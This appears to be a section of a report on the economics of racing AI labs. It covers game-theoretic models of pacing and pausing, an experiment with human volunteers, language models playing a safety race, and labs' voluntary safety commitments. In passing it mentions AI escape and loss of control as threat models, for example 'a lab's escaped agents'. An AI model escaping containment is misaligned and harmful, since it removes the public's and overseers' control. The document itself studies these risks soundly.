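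Suppose the norm needs half the group to follow it, following it takes a tenth of a member's resources, and each member loses half of their resources on average if it fails. A member's choice makes a difference only if the group is exactly one short without them. In a group of four where each of the others is as likely to comply as not, this happens 37.5 percent of the time, so complying saves a member about 19 percent of their resources on average, more than the 10 percent they give up. In a group of 20, it happens less than 18 percent of the time, so complying saves less than 9 percent and the member does better by free-riding.

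LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation spreads most easily in small groups, when compliance is easy and people think failure would be likely and harmful. It usually also helps if fewer people have to comply to protect the group. Even then, full compliance is rare. More often there are two stable outcomes. In one, nobody complies, and in the other, enough people comply to protect the group while the rest free-ride. They advise keeping agreements voluntary and avoiding long packages of demands, since a member who rejects one item may reject the whole package. They applied this to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They saw little reason to expect it to work better than earlier documents, and suggested starting with a few easy commitments and letting states fill in the details.

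The advice about small groups depends on a group being able to protect itself by following the norm, whatever happens elsewhere. This is true in the model but often not in AI safety. Three labs that agree on how to test chatbots for bad medical advice protect their own customers. But if they agree on strict containment, they are still exposed to an accident at a fourth lab. A small agreement may be easier to reach because it leaves out the developer that most needs to join.

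### An experiment with volunteers

The simulations don't show whether people behave like the simulated firms. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, the lead researcher on the original race model, tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test of the rules.

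Each volunteer represented a company in a race against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between SAFE, which moved them forward one step, and UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and earned more by choosing UNSAFE. That choice earned 2.4 points against a rival who chose SAFE and 2 against one who chose UNSAFE, while choosing SAFE earned 1 and 0.6 points respectively.

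The only drawback of unsafe choices was the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The winner's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent.

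Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose UNSAFE about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

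The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose UNSAFE 64 percent of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups took part months apart, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After the researchers allowed for nationality and other traits, the maximum risk no longer had a clear effect.

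### Why 60 and 90 percent may look alike

The game's payoffs partly explain the first failure. This comparison covers only players who are always safe or always unsafe, in a race of average length, which is nine rounds. As calculated earlier, two safe players get 59 points each and two unsafe players get 68 × (1 − *m*) each, where *m* is the maximum risk. A safe player with an unsafe rival gets 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. The unsafe rival gets the prize plus 9 × 2.4 points, all multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, or 121.6 × (1 − *m*).

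Mutual safety is stable if no player can gain by switching to unsafe play. This requires 59 to be at least 121.6 × (1 − *m*), which means *m* must be about 0.515 or more. Mutual unsafe play is stable if 68 × (1 − *m*) is at least 5.4, which means *m* must be about 0.921 or less. Only mutual unsafe play is stable when *m* is below 0.515, both are stable between 0.515 and 0.921, and only mutual safety is stable above 0.921.

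| Maximum risk | Each player, both safe | Each player, both unsafe | Unsafe player with a safe rival | Safe player with an unsafe rival | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

Both groups in the registered comparison therefore played an assurance game, so the stable outcomes alone give no reason to expect them to behave differently. But this only partly explains why the prediction failed. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player does better by being safe only if the rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe too. When it is 90 percent, a 3 percent likelihood is enough. Players who understood this should have been far more willing to play safe in the 90 percent group, but they were not.

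Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. A player who makes one unsafe move and then always plays safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step, with only a small risk of a setback. Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent risk, the only stable strategy is to start safe and copy. One advantage is that a player who copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so avoids the risk of a setback.

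When players strongly tend to copy successful strategies, this version of the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. The volunteers' unsafe play showed no such drop. Domingos and Han could match the volunteers' behaviour only by making imitation so weak that a player would copy someone who earned 50 points more just 62 percent of the time. The model then fits the averages, but mainly by adding noise.

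### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. Among players who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis treats some pairs as riskier than others throughout. This may hide some of the copying, because two strangers can become alike by copying each other early on.

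The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the relationship was slightly reversed. The title's finding agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, where the team that is behind has the stronger reason to cut safety, but the experiment adds only modest evidence.

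The 56 percent comes from players who were competing for £2, couldn't talk to each other and would never meet again, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often companies cut corners. Executives have advisers, investors and reputations, and they can negotiate with their rivals. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

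The experiment is more useful as a test of the theory. If people who have passed a test on the rules don't make safer choices when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, models that predict a sharp change leave out something about how people decide. Researchers could also use games like this to compare remedies cheaply, for instance by letting some pairs make promises or inspect each other's choices.

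Role-playing exercises offer more realism but less control. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of states and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese companies, and that it was unclear whether confident players were more accurate. If informed participants struggle to think like a particular company, volunteers who have just read a page of instructions probably do too.

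### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the volunteers (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Five of the seven were small or fast models rather than their developers' strongest. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The volunteers were in the middle, at 56 percent.

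The models also differed in how they responded to the stated risk, and some responded much more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always acting unsafely at the lowest risk level to almost never doing so at the highest, while GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level.

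People's play varied far more than the models' did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, though 13 percent of the players didn't fit any of them. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was nearly as unsafe overall as the volunteers, but it made its choices differently. The rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of human choices, did little to predict the model's.

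Two of the models also played in larger groups. The table shows how often they chose UNSAFE.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The theory of Han and colleagues suggests that players become less safe as the group grows, but neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-5.4-nano became steadily less safe in larger groups. However, there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with group size. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. Position made hardly any difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

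The models' instructions mattered much more. Models told that their company's executive was very keen on risk chose UNSAFE 50 to 98 percentage points more often than models told that the executive was very cautious. Among the volunteers, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. A language model's caution in this game therefore depends largely on its prompt, so the model is a poor stand-in for a lab's executives.

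It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent.

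## Can rival labs keep to a slower pace without an enforcer?

Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what each would do if it were sure its rivals were complying. Two of their leaders addressed this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

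Such remarks are easy to make, but if they are sincere, the labs are in an assurance game, where restraint can be stable without an outside enforcer. Fudenberg and Koh have built two models of when that happens.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen, which would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk immediately, because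 existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, which means developing at the same speed as safety, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 without any risk. Pacing is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, per unit of initial profit. If both race at full speed, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard *h* reduces their value just as extra discounting would, so racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*). If the hazard rises as the firms get further above the threshold, *h* is the "effective hazard", the constant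 hazard that would give racing the same value.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | Pacing only |

The dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1.0. In general they are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing, and either firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does. If the firms start level, one that races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced, and it earns at least as much because its rival can't go any faster. Neither firm will accept 0.40 from pacing when racing guarantees it at least 0.435. This is the deadlock described earlier, which better coordination wouldn't end.

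Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms would rather pace, and their situation is close to an assurance game. A firm that slows down alone loses profit without becoming any safer, because its rival still advances the frontier at full speed. Even an unenforced agreement could help, since it could give each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other. Mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable in the model, but it doesn't show how two firms already racing would reach the better outcome.

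The upper line depends on a firm that is ahead. If the leader is at the threshold and the follower is below it, the leader alone decides whether there is any risk. Suppose the follower always races. While the leader paces, its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 1 and the follower's progress lowers them at the same rate, so they stay flat. Pacing would be worth one third if the follower never caught up. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345, so the leader does better by racing. At 1.2, racing is worth only 0.3125, so the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though the follower keeps racing.

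That is why racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium above 1.0. The result uses a strict definition of equilibrium, under which a strategy must be the best choice in every position the firms could reach, including those where one is ahead. If two firms are level and each is certain the other will race, neither has a reason to slow down, however high the hazard. A high hazard makes restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee that a race already under way will end.

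### Large leads and late starts

In another part of the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the follower is 0.1 behind a leader at the threshold. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Pacing is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms then pace, but only 0.340 if both then race. Racing from the start is worth 0.345, so the leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

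The larger a firm's lead, the more it gives up by letting its rival catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader will let this happen only if its lead is below about 0.29. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead made the race safer. In this model, profits keep depending on the size of the lead, so a firm that is far ahead may refuse to slow down. Pacing is therefore easier to arrange between firms that are nearly level.

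A pause is also easier to arrange early. With the same hazard, two firms that are level with each other will pause and wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, which means a wait of about 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, both prefer to race forever, because a longer pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the existing danger while they waited.

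Faster safety progress reduces what a lab gives up by holding back. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the dividing lines fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, is now compatible with pacing, and at 0.9 racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety improves.

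### The threat behind the agreement

Between the two lines, firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheated and was immediately found out would lower its payoff from 0.40 to 0.345, so it doesn't cheat.

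Labs can threaten to race if a rival cheats, and they need no court or regulator to carry out the threat. But if racing carries a constant risk of disaster each year, a disaster eventually happens, and it would harm the lab that carried out the threat and everyone else as much as the cheat.

The threat also works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't observe the model and it produces neither profit nor risk. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both have the same top speed.

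The table applies the paper's formula to constant hazards. If a firm could cheat undetected forever, its profits would grow at a rate of 1.5, because it would be racing while its rival kept to half speed.

| Hazard | Cheating, found out at once | Cheating, never found out | Pacing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
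| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.370 | 0.40 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, even a short lag breaks the agreement. At 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag almost seven times as long. At 1.2, cheating is unprofitable even if it stays secret, because the cheating firm's own models create the danger. These lags can't be converted into months, since the example isn't fitted to real profits or discount rates. But the example shows why a gap between the models labs use internally and those they release could undermine an agreement that would otherwise hold.

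Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work at the company. Openness could be dangerous in the earlier racing models, where teams chose their safety level only once. But firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use information about a rival's progress to detect cheating and respond to it.

The longer a pause lasts, the faster countries may need to detect a secret restart. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that computing power keeps growing during a pause between countries, so a secret restart would take less and less time to succeed.

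### When stopping is final

The firms in that model can always resume development. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, each of the two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good, perhaps because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but only up to a ceiling. Once the danger is great enough, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms find out only after a delay, they enter a war of attrition. Both want the race to end, but each wants the other to stop first, because the first to stop falls behind until its rival finds out. If the delay is very long, both may continue until disaster strikes. If it is short, they always stop, but they overshoot the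 ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

When each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection can either weaken or strengthen an agreement to stop together. A firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which tempts it not to stop at the agreed moment. It also loses less by stopping first, because the rival will soon see and can follow. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can destroy such an agreement and a larger one can restore it. A pause that labs can quickly reverse avoids part of this difficulty, since a lab can start again if it finds that its rival hasn't stopped.

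### Three labs competing for a prize

These two models show when restraint can be stable, but not how much it would slow AI development. Gan tries to estimate this with the three-lab model introduced earlier. The model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to existing ones.

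A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan compares the race with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, set at the level that is best for the three together.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
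|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also required every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

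Labs race partly because of this contest and partly because each bears only part of the harm it risks (the hazard externality). Suppose one lab considers a month's delay. Delayed earnings would reduce its expected value by 0.25 percent, and worse odds of winning the prize would reduce it by another 2.5 percent. The lab receives only a third of the benefit of its own delay, so it will wait only if the total benefit is at least three times its loss, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground to another, and the labs together count the whole benefit. They accept another month whenever it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

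The two forces multiply each other, so how much each one matters depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 39 percent. The 65 percent given earlier is the average of these two figures.

A research share of 0.06 percent is nearly a complete halt at first, but the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months it has grown almost 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the labs' entire initial supply. If capabilities were barely improving, investors might not pay for that growth, and the same rule would then take much longer than 69 months.

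A constant share may not be the best rule either. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that a constant limit on research computing adds most of its time early in the takeoff. Extra time is more useful near the end, when going too fast is riskier and AI is better able to help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

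### One lab's restraint

If a single lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule brings, which isn't negligible for one lab out of three. But the model's formulas imply that the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would drop from one third to about 1 percent.

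Smaller acts of restraint may have no influence on rivals. In Gan's model, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and speed up when it is worth less. In the baseline case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals do neither. This is less hopeful than the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which rivals slow down. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a credible commitment to caution can even leave every firm better off.

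Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a similar temptation but can resist it. In Gan's model, the pledge fails largely because labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its defection. Real labs can revise their plans every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they often can't see what their rivals are doing, which makes them more like Gan's labs.

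### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, the race ends if the labs immediately publish all their findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all three forward together. A lab that speeds up alone gets only a third of the gain from earlier arrival that it would get if all three sped up, and adds a third of the danger, so it weighs the two in the same proportion as it would under a common rule. The labs' average research share falls to the same 0.06 percent.

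This openness goes much further than what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Their firms need to know how capable a rival's models are, but not how to build them. Full publication would also give the findings to foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out. And because Gan treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, the calculation doesn't include harm outsiders could do with published methods.

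### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers the figures only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The example also supposes that regulation based on risk assessments would cut the danger to about 40 percent. Gan uses that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

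Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then sets the strength of the contest so that a 50 percent share is an equilibrium. The model shows that if labs race that hard despite that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it, and something like a contest must explain the rest. It doesn't predict an 18-month race, because the share of computing power that labs spend on racing is an assumption.

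No contest fits if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the externality alone then push labs beyond a 50 percent share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure used in the model should be higher, since the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, but a lab that believed the surveys would race even without a prize.

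The calibration also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in a shorter time, so hurrying reduces exposure to it by more. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent does better by almost stopping or by going at full speed than by matching them. If Gan instead keeps the contest as strong as in the baseline, all three labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

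### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which leading AI companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab in the model raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is a larger improvement than one lab's restraint brings, even though the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. This leaves no computing power for customers, which is possible only because revenue from customers has no weight in the model, so real labs would probably offset less of the benefit.

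Labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 percent if they kept the same pace, but they go faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

Gan's model leaves out what might be the most important effect of audits in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which is to shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive. Audits would do this if auditors told each lab how far its rivals' internal models had progressed. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it doesn't ensure that labs will learn about their rivals' progress.

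### What the labs' interests leave out

A pace that suits the labs may still be far too dangerous for everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profit in a disaster. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer to race, although this carries a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. They accept the risk partly because they value profits one unit of time away at only 5 percent of profits today. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they gave any weight to the harm to others.

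Cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate hazards, firms that are patient enough can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits.

Gan's common rule similarly maximises the value of the three labs. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, which would justify going more slowly, and the benefits customers would get from better AI, which could justify going faster. The remaining 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe is therefore the level that is best for the labs, and the public might choose a different one.

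Neither model lets labs decide how much to contribute to safety research. In one, the safety threshold rises at a speed the firms can't influence, and in the other, Gan fixes each lab's safety share. A real lab could keep to an agreed pace and still leave its rivals to do the research that makes the next step safe.

Both models also assume that the labs agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose firm A in Fudenberg and Koh's example believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.3. B expects 0.435 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races whatever A does. If A knows this, it has no reason to hold back either.

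## What have AI labs promised jointly, and what have they kept?

The table lists the main joint promises the leading labs have made since 2023. The labs' record of keeping them gives some idea of how much such promises achieve. Only the European code is backed by a penalty, which comes from a law that binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

| Commitment | Companies that signed | Main promises | Penalty |
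|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, then Apple in 2024 | Test models, protect weights, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and stay within its limits | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20 | Follow set methods for transparency, copyright and safety | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
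| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of control and audit | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | Disclose risks, share incident reports, be able to shut models down | None |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September. Besides the promises in the table, they agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, reward outsiders who report flaws, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues.

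The White House commitments were narrow in scope. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, while the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company could therefore release weaker models without testing them and still keep its commitments.

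Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes guidance on implementing safety frameworks and lets its members exchange information about risks.

### How well companies kept them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got no point if the team found no evidence, even if it had kept its promise without publicising it.

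The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sell their products. All 16 published information about what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, although half the companies made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight that did still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was only 34 percent. Nine companies showed that they shared information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

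Protection of model weights scored lowest, at 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) The scores measure disclosure, and a company may keep quiet about its security so as not to help an attacker. Labs also have their own reasons to protect their weights from theft, so the low score is better evidence of limited disclosure than of weak protection. Limited disclosure still matters for a shared standard, because a lab that knows nothing about its rivals' security has no reason to trust it.

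The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's guidance may have helped, but all six had also signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signers' business better. Inflection, the only early signer outside the forum, scored 37 percent, but one company is too few to separate the two explanations.

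The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because companies got credit for work they might have done anyway. To make this easier to judge in future, Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and a public report from each company six months after it signs.

### Seoul and the European code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, neither of which had joined the White House commitments.

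The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta published its framework in the month of the second summit. But GovAI, as mentioned earlier, counted only 12 companies with such frameworks. Even if all 12 had made the Seoul commitments, eight of the 20 signatories would have been without one.

The larger weakness is that each company sets its own limit, judges whether it has reached that limit, and can rewrite it. In 2026, Anthropic stopped promising a fixed level of safety regardless of what its rivals did. That seems inconsistent with what it signed in Seoul, but it faced no sanction.

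The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, differs because it is based on a law, the AI Act, which requires developers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, manage severe risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the code or by other means. Either way, the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

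OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. One would expect this choice if labs are in an assurance game over safety but in a deadlock over records of training data. However, most other large labs accepted all three chapters, perhaps because they would face the Act's duties anyway.

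### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs have made their own rules depend partly on how their rivals behave. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

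Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser, because the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in its 2026 policy, described earlier, before any rival had forced it to.

One can defend these clauses as prudent reciprocity. If someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards at one lab mostly send that person elsewhere. A lab may also be willing to adopt a demanding rule only if it can relax the rule when others cheat, and the others have a reason not to cheat if they know the lab would respond that way.

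A critic could argue that such policies let one developer's weak safeguards lower standards at other labs. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and lab A is at 8 when a newcomer releases a comparable model at 3. A clause like OpenAI's would let A drop to 4 if A judged that this added little to the overall risk. If lab B's policy depends on what the field does, B could then justify lowering its own safeguards by citing two rivals at 4 or below. Neither lab would need an outsider to approve the change.

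The case for reciprocity is also much weaker for containment than for misuse. A lab's escaped agents are no less harmful when a rival's have escaped too, so a rival's lapse is no reason for the lab to relax its own containment.

In June 2026 Anthropic made the opposite kind of conditional offer, to pause if others verifiably did so too. The two positions resemble the two copying strategies in the race experiment by Domingos and Han. A lab that keeps its safeguards until a rival drops its own starts safe and then copies, while one that offers to stop once others have stopped starts unsafe and then copies. Two labs that both follow the second strategy will race forever, although either would stop if the other did. An offer like Anthropic's can't lower anyone's standards, but it can produce a pause only with a common starting date and a way to check that labs have stopped.

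It is also unclear how much the offer allows. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If the "others" include Chinese developers, the condition will be very hard to meet.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of several labs, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. No company promised anything, but the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

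John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This is useful in an assurance game because each lab could now see that senior people at its rivals shared its worry. But the labs still didn't know what those rivals would do, since people who sign a request to a government give up nothing if it fails. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

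### The Hugging Face incident

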